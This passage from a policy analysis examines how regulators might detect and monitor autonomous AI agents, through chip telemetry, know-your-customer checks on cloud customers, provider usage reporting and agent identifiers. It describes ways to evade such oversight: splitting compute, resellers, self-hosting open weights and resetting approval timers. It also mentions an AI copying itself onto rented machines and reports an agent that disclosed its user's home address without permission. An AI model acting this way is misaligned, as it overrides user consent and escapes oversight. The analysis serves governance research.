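The families group models by type, not by use. The project's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen and checks whether a model is at least as large as its operator claims, or no larger. This works because the amount of arithmetic and data in each layer depends on the model's dimensions. A check like this could expose a cloud company that had quietly substituted a smaller model, but it could not tell an agent from a service running the same model.

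Studies of network traffic have come closer to recognizing agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) showed that patterns in encrypted traffic can reveal which agent someone is using and even the user's type of occupation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.866 for identifying the agent, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. *PolicySniff* (2026) used signals from a shared chip to infer the policy state of a programming agent, but the researchers had chosen that agent in advance. None of these results shows that an inspector could tell an unknown agent from a bounded service, and no published study appears to have tested whether chip telemetry would make this possible.

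### Reinforcement learning that looks like agent use

Agentic reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell even whether a model is being trained, because most of the chips may be running inference. In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues sent new parameters to the six inference chips after every update, so the model could change several times during one rollout.

Rollouts and model updates can also run on different machines. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia software that runs rollouts as a separate web service, which receives tasks from the training program and returns finished attempts with their rewards. An inspector who visited only the rollout machines would find a model using tools in many sandboxes, with no backward pass. A company that serves programming agents to customers could have much the same setup. A training detector would report inference on these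 machines. An agent detector, if one existed, might report agents even if the developer was training a bounded bug-repair service.

Sending new parameters to the rollout machines might reveal the training. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the machines would receive that much after each update. Taps on the network cables, like those Cankaya and colleagues propose, might detect these regular transfers. The signal would be much weaker if the developer used LoRA and sent only the small set of added parameters.

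### Signals detailed enough to reveal text

An inspector could try to make up for weak signals by measuring more closely. One reading a second is very coarse, because in the busiest of Luo and colleagues' chat tests the chips generated about 1,500 tokens each second, for up to about 20 requests at once. To spot a tool call among those tokens, an inspector would need signals detailed enough to follow individual tokens, and such signals can expose what people write.

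Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text can be recovered from one such signal. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. Each layer sends every token to 4 of its 32 parallel blocks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second model to reconstruct the text from these selections alone. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly.

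This is possible because the choices carry a lot of information. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one of them takes at most

log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits

Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert choices for one token carry up to 206 bits of information. Much of this repeats from layer to layer or depends on the surrounding text, but a small part would be enough to identify the token.

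The experiment used a complete record of the expert choices, which an inspector would first have to extract from the chip. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work that inferred these choices from a chip's performance counters. Adding random errors to the record made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether the method transfers to other models, or systematically study longer passages. They recommend that operators protect expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

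The slow counters that Rahman and Tajdari used are much safer for privacy, but they average over so many tokens that they reveal little about any one customer's calls. More detailed signals could expose private conversations, and the inspector would still have to work out whether a system has an open-ended goal. A provider that runs the model for its customers usually already has their requests in readable form, so an inspector with the authority to ask for them would have little reason to reconstruct them from hardware signals.

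## Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, may never see the text their customers process, but they can find out who those customers are. Several proposals would apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to these companies, requiring them to verify customers' identities and sometimes to ask what customers intend to do. Many firms that run agents rent their chips, so a list of verified renters seems like a natural place to look for those firms.

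### From bank accounts to computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. Under American law, a bank must identify its customers, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, check risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses this system as the model for a similar one in computing. It also describes problems with the banking rules. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split larger sums across days or accounts to avoid being reported. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. By one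 estimate, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

A bank also knows more about the transfers it has to report than a cloud company knows about its customers' computing. The bank carries out the transfer, so it knows the amount, the sender and the recipient. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer used them for.

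### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the United States to require identity checks only for very large customers. They suggested starting at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the checks would apply to a handful of customers who could easily afford them.

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so they already have the data to apply such a threshold. Multiplying a customer's chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives the most computation the customer could have performed. Egan and Heim proposed warning customers when they reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who crossed it without completing the checks would lose access.

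The checks might cover the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors. The provider would record each owner's and key staff member's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and compare these details with official registries. The customer would also describe in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would then report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computation than the leading models need.

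Egan and Heim preferred identity checks to stricter limits on chip sales because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. But they designed the scheme to cover the training of advanced models and left inference for later work.

A footnote in their paper does deal with agents directly. An AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for instance to make copies of itself, so they wanted providers to verify that a legitimate legal entity was behind each account. This is a sensible precaution, because a runaway system with a stolen payment card would have trouble producing proof of incorporation and a director's passport. The check would not stop the business assistant, however, because its owner could verify the account once and give it the password.

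### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and six colleagues, extends the idea beyond identity checks by proposing four roles for companies that provide computing power.

| Role | What the provider does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines from theft and attack | Mostly information about its own systems and who has access to them |
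| Record keeper | Keeps a general record of who used how much computing power | Customer identity, type of chip, chip-hours |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and some of what they report about their work | Identity documents, and technical readings that suggest training or inference |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Evidence of a violation, or of a missing license, tied to an account |

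Cloud providers could probably use the usage data they already collect to verify how much computation a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, verifying more detailed facts, such as which data went into a model, would require access to the customer's code and data, or new technical methods that let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

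The record keeper and the enforcer can be useful even when nobody has classified the system in advance. Suppose the cake-box assistant sends the same bakery 4,000 emails in one night. The owner complains, and an investigator traces the messages to a machine at a cloud company, whose records name the firm that rented it. If the firm does not answer, the cloud company can turn the machine off. The researchers give the example of disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm. In both cases, the provider responds after the system has acted, so some of the damage may already have occurred.

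These roles apply to companies that rent out computing power for customers to use as they like. The researchers exclude services that provide access to a ready-made AI model. If the owner of the business assistant sends its requests to a model that a developer hosts, the developer is the cloud company's customer, and the cloud company may have no record of the assistant's owner.

### American rules since 2024

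BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a January proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their own customers. The department could restrict accounts held by foreigners with a record of cyberattacks, or accounts from whole countries where many such attackers rent American machines. A provider with good defenses against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

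The identity checks are based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, while the training reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which has been rescinded. As of late 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized either part. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025.

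Even people who shared the proposal's aims had doubts about it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks as an important step but wanted the department to wait to monitor AI training until allied countries agreed to matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who disliked the reports could rent machines elsewhere.

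Since then, the American government has focused on keeping computing power from China and other rivals. For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014.

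Two bills in Congress address the gap:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House took it up on January 12, 2026, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows, and the bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.
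- The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

In January 2026, before Congress had finished, the Commerce Department made identity checks a condition of some chip exports to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A wider rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

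Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips to get a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. With that many, a company could in principle repeat DeepSWE's six-day training run in half a day.

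The rule gives data center operators a strong reason to learn who owns their customers. Its license requirement depends only on where a customer is based and how much computing power it gets, so a Chinese translation company and a Chinese operator of autonomous agents need the same license.

### What a customer's file contains

Suppose the translation bureau and the owner of the business assistant each rent eight H100s for 30 days, and a new law requires full identity checks on both. Their provider might then have these two files.

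| Entry | Translation bureau | Owner of the business assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered company, two verified directors | Registered company, two verified directors |
| Location | Lisbon | Leeds |
| Use of chips | 5,760 chip-hours | 5,760 chip-hours |
| Largest possible computation | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Stated purpose | AI text services for businesses | AI text services for businesses |

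Both customers described their purpose accurately. The provider knows whom to call, where to send a court order and how large a training run each customer could have completed. However, it does not know that one customer's model answers requests while the other's sends messages to strangers overnight.

A better form would help somewhat. The provider could ask whether the system acts without a person's request, which accounts it can use and who can stop it. Honest customers would answer, and those who lied might face a penalty. But the provider would be relying on the customer's own answers, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers can have difficulty verifying how customers plan to use the machines. A customer could also answer truthfully and, a month later, add a timer that starts the system without a request and give it the password to an email account.

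### A trillion parameters on eight chips

The two firms in this example rent very little, but that can be enough to run an advanced AI system. Several of the strongest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, and a single machine can run a model of that size.

The main constraint is memory. Even with a mixture-of-experts model, the chips have to hold all the parameters, because the next token may need different ones. If the firm stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, a trillion parameters take up

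10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 640. That leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and fits on eight of the newer H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each.

A machine with eight H100s has a peak speed of about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The rescinded federal order's reporting threshold for clusters was more than 12,000 times as high. Egan and Heim's threshold is also far beyond such a machine, which would need about a hundred years at 40 percent of peak speed to perform 10^25 operations. That total is somewhat below outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.

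One machine can also run more than one agent. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example has 100 billion active parameters, so an assistant that uses it to process 10 million tokens a day needs 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Chips usually reach a much smaller fraction of their peak speed when generating text than when training a model. At 10 percent of peak, the eight chips would perform about 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP a day, enough for 34 assistants. Renting the chips would cost around $190 a day at about $1 per chip-hour, the price implied by Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures.

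### Splitting the work, reselling it or buying the machine

Egan and Heim expected structuring to appear in computing too. A developer might break a large project into smaller ones, or rent from several companies under different names. They thought this would be difficult for the largest training runs. Developers prefer to train on thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, and orders of that size usually involve negotiating with a sales team.

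The argument for identity checks on cloud customers is much weaker for running agents than for training models. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging data, but copies of a finished model do not. A firm with 1,000 agents could run them on 30 machines, each rented from a different cloud company, and lose almost no speed. Each company would have a small customer with an ordinary bill.

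Providers could compare their customer lists to find such firms. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that would show two companies which customers they share without revealing the rest. American antitrust law may restrict these exchanges between competitors, though regulators have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. The method also works only if a customer uses the same identity everywhere, so a firm that has set up 30 shell companies would not appear on two lists under one name.

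The November rule partly addresses this problem, because its limit applies to the total across "linked" data centers that share resources and operate as a whole. But a customer that rents from unconnected companies might still stay under the limit at each one.

Resellers hide customers in a simpler way. If the owner of the business assistant rents from a small hosting firm, which rents from a large cloud company, the large company's records identify the hosting firm rather than the owner. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' identities themselves. Those checks could fail if a reseller were careless or dishonest, and each additional reseller in the chain would add another place where they could fail.

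The owner can also buy a machine. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that smaller companies and unknown owners outside China have enough chips for about 420,000 eight-chip machines. Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to hardware sellers and to companies that use their own chips. A check at the point of sale would record the buyer's name, but not how much the buyer used the machine or whether it later changed hands.

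Open-weight models make all these routes matter more. Users can run a private model only through its developer or a cloud company the developer has authorized, and either can refuse an unverified customer. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model needs neither. If a cloud company refuses to rent it a machine, the firm can take its copy to another company or run it in its own office.

### Who would bear the cost

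Egan and Heim's scheme imposes little burden because it covers so few customers. A rule that covered everyone with eight chips would also apply to university groups, startups, film studios and weather forecasters. They did think a lighter check on all cloud customers could be appropriate, with full investigations only for the largest. A light check might be enough to trace the owner of a runaway assistant, although it would be easier to get past with a false name than a full investigation.

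Some people would fail even a light check through no fault of their own. A refugee who works as a programmer may have no valid passport, and a provider may be unable to consult the company registry of a poor or isolated country. The full version could affect many more. Egan and Heim's possible signs of high risk include internet addresses in a country of concern and managers with current ties to research institutions there. A medical startup could match that profile because its technical director also teaches at a Chinese university. In their scheme, a match leads to a report, and further rules would determine whether the customer is refused. But a provider that earns $190 a day from a customer may find it cheaper to refuse them than to investigate.

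Small cloud companies would also pay more per customer. If software and staff for identity checks cost at least $100,000 a year, a provider with 200 customers would have to recover at least $500 from each, while one with 200,000 would need at least 50 cents. When the Commerce Department asked companies in 2021 what they already collected, they said they normally required an email address and a means of payment, so verifying identities would be new work for many of them. The department said its proposed standards would take a provider's size and risks into account, but i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, still had "grave concerns" about the harm to a wide range of companies and to users who value their privacy.

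Anonymous research would also become harder. A computer scientist may want to show that a well-known model leaks personal data without revealing their identity to its developer beforehand, and a journalist may use a rented machine to search leaked documents. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so the company that checks the researcher's passport may be the one whose model the researcher is testing.

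### When a fleet of agents needs rented chips

Defenders of identity checks can reply that a few dozen agents matter less than a few hundred thousand, and that running so many would take a lot of computing power. The estimate of 34 assistants per machine gives a rough idea of how much.

| Assistants | H100s needed | Rent per day | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8 | $190 | One machine |
| 1,000 | 230 | $5,600 | About 30 machines |
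| 3,200 | 760 | $18,000 | The limit in the November 2026 rule |
| 10,000 | 2,300 | $56,000 | A small data center |
| 430,000 | 101,000 | $2.4 million | The cluster size in the rescinded federal order |

The reply is weak for 1,000 assistants, because a medium-sized company could buy the 30 machines needed or rent them from many providers. It is somewhat stronger for 10,000, which would need 2,300 H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 1.6 megawatts before cooling, far more than an ordinary office can supply. The owner could still divide the work, but would need either a data center or many rental accounts. At several hundred thousand assistants, few organizations other than large technology companies and governments could avoid renting from a major provider, which would know its customer's name.

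These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a model with 10 billion active parameters were good enough, the same chips could run about ten times as many assistants. Using each chip more efficiently would raise the number further, while agents that used more tokens on harder tasks would lower it.

Even when an order is very large, a provider cannot tell from it what the customer is running. The 760 chips that support 3,200 business assistants could instead translate about 16 million contracts a day. To find out, the provider would have to ask the customer or see the requests that reach the model.

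## Reports on use from model providers

A company that serves a model over the internet receives the text of every request its customers make. Usage reporting would require such companies to tell an authority about certain uses of their models. It is the first control considered so far that could draw on text showing what an AI system is doing.

### Who sees what an agent does

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use the term "deployer" for a company that runs an AI system for users. A deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while the other companies involved see much less. The deployer may choose not to keep those inputs and outputs.

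| Company | What it normally sees | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting out machines | Customer's name, type of chip, hours of use | Prompts, answers and tool calls |
| Provider of a model only | Prompts, answers, tool calls and the results that come back in the next prompt | Whether the customer's scaffold really did what the model asked |
| Provider of a complete agent | All of that, plus timers, connected accounts and approvals | Events outside the connected accounts |
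| Email service, shop or bank | Requests to its own service | Everything else the agent does |

Suppose the owner of the cake-box assistant runs the loop on an office computer and sends each request to a hosted model. By the fourth round, the provider has received the standing instruction, the search results, the bakery's web page and the text of the email. It can also see that the requests arrive at two in the morning, with no messages from a person in between. Someone reading a log of these requests could distinguish the assistant from the translation bureau within a minute.

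The provider still cannot verify everything in the log. If the scaffold adds the words "the owner approved this" to the prompt, the provider cannot tell whether a person clicked a button or a line of code wrote the sentence. A company can also serve a model to a second company, which modifies the system and serves it to the public. Only the second company then knows who the user is, even though the first has the text.

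Even a company that runs the whole agent needs to organize its records by agent rather than by model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, send different tasks to different models to save computation. A log sorted by model would split a week of one Dot's activity across several files.

### How providers look for misuse now

Providers already monitor use, mainly for crime and other harm. They usually start with a classifier, a program that scores each request or conversation for signs of a forbidden use. If the score passes a set level, the provider can block the answer, pause the account or send the case to a human reviewer. Chan and colleagues note that this monitoring can happen in real time without storing anything, but works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. Patterns that develop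 more slowly show up only in activity logs, which the provider keeps and examines later.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators read detected activity to find out what the user was doing, try to establish who is responsible, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. Their leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, partner organizations and public information. Google limits abuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling malicious accounts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines what analysts saw on Gemini with evidence from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins at other companies.

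Reports from model providers contain detailed evidence about agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognized it. In most of the cyber operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

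In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, or organizing AI agents to carry out an operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Anthropic has updated its classifiers accordingly, so at least one provider already treats agent-like use as a warning sign. But the analysis covered only banned accounts, and legitimate users, such as bookkeepers, may organize their agents just as well.

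Current misuse monitoring differs from a search for general agents mainly in what a reviewer has to judge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations, which a reviewer can recognize from their content whether or not an agent is involved. The cake-box assistant might never write an objectionable sentence. Its reviewer would have to decide whether "find new customers" is too open-ended an instruction, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree.

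Providers can also check users' identities before allowing sensitive uses. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organizations for a government-issued identity document before they could build on its most advanced models. Such checks are useful in fields like cybersecurity, where a legitimate tester and an attacker may send the same request. They fail when somebody steals an account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it against other organizations for about three weeks, so an identity check on that account would have identified the company whose key was stolen.

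### What would make an agent reportable

A reporting law would need to define which agents it covers. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging agents that make large transactions, use a lot of computation or start many sub-agents of their own. The definition could also consider how long an agent works without a person, what permissions it holds and how wide a range of goals it accepts. Until recently a few experimental systems would have met these criteria, but consumer products now do too.

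Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent within a month and a half, and that about 25 percent of them used it on any given day. That makes roughly 2.5 million daily users. OpenAI launched Dots, also in September, for customers on its more expensive plans, then opened it on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month and to customers in Europe.

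Muse and Dots would both meet a simple duration test. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and works toward its user's goals around the clock. Ordinary office software does the same. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared business agents that prepare reports and answer messages while the staff are away. The other markers are little better at distinguishing agents from services.

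| Marker | A possible rule | Lawful products it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Works for a day without a new instruction | Muse, Dots, workspace agents | A break-in that takes three hours |
| Permissions | Can send email and make purchases | Muse and Dots, once users connect their accounts | An agent with only an email account |
| Spending | Makes a purchase above $150 | Muse, whose average purchase is over $200 | The cake-box assistant, which buys nothing |
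| Copies | Starts other agents | Research tools that divide a job among helpers | One agent that works alone for months |
| Range of goals | Accepts goals in any field | Muse and Dots | A spying agent with a single job |

One intruder in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Permissions become more informative if the rule is based on what an agent can do *without* approval. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something. A second agent, the Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Dots need approval for purchases, and they use read-only tools for unprompted research. The cake-box assistant, by contrast,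 emails strangers without approval.

Approval is also an imperfect marker. Meta executives told Axios that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, so Muse lets some previously authorized tasks proceed without asking. Approval systems can also fail, and TechSpot describes a case in which Muse gave a stranger on Facebook Marketplace its user's home address without permission and invited the stranger over.

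The range of an agent's goals is closest to what worried Drexler and Bostrom, and the hardest to measure. Meta advertises that Muse can take on "big audacious goals", but many of its users want help with groceries. A provider could count the fields in which an agent has acted, but that would rank a family's agent that handles school forms, taxes and a broken boiler above an agent built only to make money.

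A combination of markers would work better than any single one. A law might require a report only when an agent has run for a week without a response from a person, can spend money or contact strangers without approval, and can start copies of itself or rent its own machines. Muse and Dots, as their makers describe them, would mostly fall outside that rule. The cake-box assistant would too, until its owner let it rent machines or start copies. Even then, the owner could avoid the rule by pressing a button every six days, much as bank customers once split their deposits to avoid reports.

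### Ten million agents, a hundred of them prohibited

As with detecting hidden training, most reports will be false if the target is rare enough. Suppose providers run 10 million agents and the law prohibits 100 of them. The providers' test has a sensitivity of 99 percent, meaning that it flags 99 percent of the prohibited agents, and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, meaning that it also flags 1 percent of the lawful ones. Then

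true reports = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false reports = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

About one report in a thousand concerns a prohibited agent. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each report, reading them all takes about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 28 people. If the test ran every day and each day's errors were independent, it would flag 26 percent of lawful agents (1 − 0.99^30), or 2.6 million, at least once in 30 days.

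The providers would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 to make half the reports correct without losing sensitivity. The table shows more realistic ways to improve the result, again with invented rates.

| Procedure | True reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Stricter test: 80% sensitivity, 0.01% false alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
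| Original test, applied only to 100,000 agents that act without approval, 90 of them prohibited | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Original test, then a second check with 95% sensitivity and 1% false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same two stages, then an investigation with 95% sensitivity and 1% false alarms | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The stricter test misses 20 prohibited agents instead of one. Staged review misses only 11 and produces a list that an authority could act on. It is also practical, because investigators examine about 1,100 cases rather than 100,000. At one day per case, that would take about five people a year.

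The stages of a staged review may make the same mistakes. If the second check uses the same log as the first, a lawful agent that looked suspicious before will probably look suspicious again. If the second check cleared only 80 percent of the false alarms, about 20,000 would still go to the investigators. A second stage therefore needs new information, such as the agent's permissions, its payments or an answer from its owner. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged action until the user confirms it, as banks do with unusual card payments. That would stop a runaway agent, but the owner of a prohibited agent would confirm the action.

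The assumed rates are probably generous, because "general agent" would be a legal category with many borderline cases, whereas a laboratory test for a disease checks a matter of fact. Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts cannot be used to estimate better rates, because it leaves out both the offenders the company missed and the innocent users it examined.

### Identifiers and activity logs

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent produced it, and possibly which agent. In a request to a shop, it could be a short line of code that the customer never sees. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" with further facts, such as the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and the companies responsible for it.

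*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further. Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user, so two copies of the same model would have different IDs. An instance's ID could link to past incidents and to the instance that created it. If an agent running an influence campaign starts a separate agent for each person it targets, an investigator who finds one of these agents could follow the links back to the first. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the paper points out that people may still not know which one.

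The recipient needs four assurances before relying on an ID:

- Nobody altered it on the way.
- The named author really issued it.
- It belongs to this agent, and the agent has not borrowed another's.
- The author is trustworthy.

Encrypted connections deal with the first problem and digital signatures with the second. Existing standards for tracing the origin of images and text could help with the third. The fourth has no technical solution, because if the cake-box firm runs its own model and writes its own card, it can put anything on the card.

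The paper recommended only limited experiments in 2024, and said services should remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how often they could make requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* said that online services might refuse agents that did not identify themselves, and this has begun to happen. TechSpot reports that Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop on its site, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly, and that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon may have commercial reasons as well, since the largest shop may not benefit from agents that compare prices everywhere. Still, the dispute shows that a big retailer can demand identification even if no law requires it.

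Activity logs are more developed, because products need them to function. Muse shows its user a full record of what it has done and plans to do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents could be easier to follow than human employees, since software can record its own actions automatically. It also warns that agents act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring. Chan and colleagues would include in the log an agent's running time, its use of memory and the computation it has used so far. An official could use those entries to distinguish the translation form from the business assistant, provided that somebody kept the log and the official had a right to see it.

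### Whether to make reporting mandatory

A usage report would depend on how a system works, whereas a developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong. A usage report could therefore cover an agent that had hurt nobody, without implying that its owner had done anything more than run it.

Voluntary misuse reports don't fill the gap. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities "where appropriate" and says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate how common any kind of agent is. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who appeared to use several companies' models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the point. An authority that received reports from every provider could put the parts together.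 *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) says governments should start studying agents with their developers while the technology is young.

The first objection to the rule is the 100,000 false reports. A company that faces a fine for missing an agent, but not for reporting a harmless one, will report too much. The reports would also reduce privacy. The objection that most undermines the rule's purpose is that people can run an agent without a model provider. Fox Business says in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run. People can combine OpenClaw with Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that Meta offers for download. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fits on one machine with eight H100s.

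Most people would not rent that machine, because it costs about $190 a day on the earlier estimate and a Dots subscription costs $20 a month. But a firm that shares the machine among 34 assistants would pay less than $6 a day for each. People who expect to be reported have the best reason to pay. If 60 of the 100 prohibited agents moved to private machines and the lawful ones stayed, the original test would yield 40 true reports and the same 100,000 false ones, or one true report for every 2,500 false ones.

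Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach agents that no provider runs. Cloud companies could ask their largest customers for proof that they keep logs or use identifiers, but this would miss a firm with only one machine. Banks, shops and email services could also require identifiers, which works wherever the model runs because the agent has to use their services. But an agent can try to pass as a person by using the ordinary website, and a small business such as a bakery has no way to check whether its email comes from agents. If too many services required certified agents, people would also have to rely on a few large providers and accept their terms.

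Reporting numbers instead of names would avoid several of these problems. Each provider would publish how many of its agents ran for more than a day, how many could spend money without approval and how many started other agents. Officials would learn how common open-ended agents are, which nobody outside the companies now knows. A 1 percent error in these counts would do no harm, whereas the same error rate in accusations would send investigators after 100,000 innocent people. Users would not need to move to private machines to avoid being reported, because the counts would not identify them. Reports on individual agents could then be limited to cases that had passed a human investigation.

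A provider can't report even the count unless it can see what its agents do. Meta plans to introduce a version of Muse that encrypts the agent's whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Meta says it will have no access, so it would know little more about a Muse than a cloud company knows about a rented chip. A law requiring providers to report use would have to exempt or forbid this product.

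## What monitoring costs in privacy and confidentiality

Meta's encrypted Muse would suit people who want an agent to read their email without Meta reading it. A law that banned the product, or made providers monitor agents in some other way, would have four drawbacks. Other people might read private text. Companies would keep text they now delete, so a thief could steal it or a court could demand it years later. An authority with the power to punish would receive some of it. And people who knew about the monitoring might stop asking an AI system about an illness, a lawsuit or a political group.

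Monitoring can reduce privacy and confidentiality by storing messages or by scanning them, and either can happen without the other. A provider can store logs that nobody opens, and a classifier can scan a message that the provider deletes a second later.

| Kind of monitoring | Reading | Keeping | Sharing with an authority | Changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No content | Passports and company records | Names and addresses | Anonymous researchers stay away |
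| Chip telemetry, one reading a second | No content | Readings about machines | How busy a company's chips are, possibly a trade secret | Little, for ordinary users |
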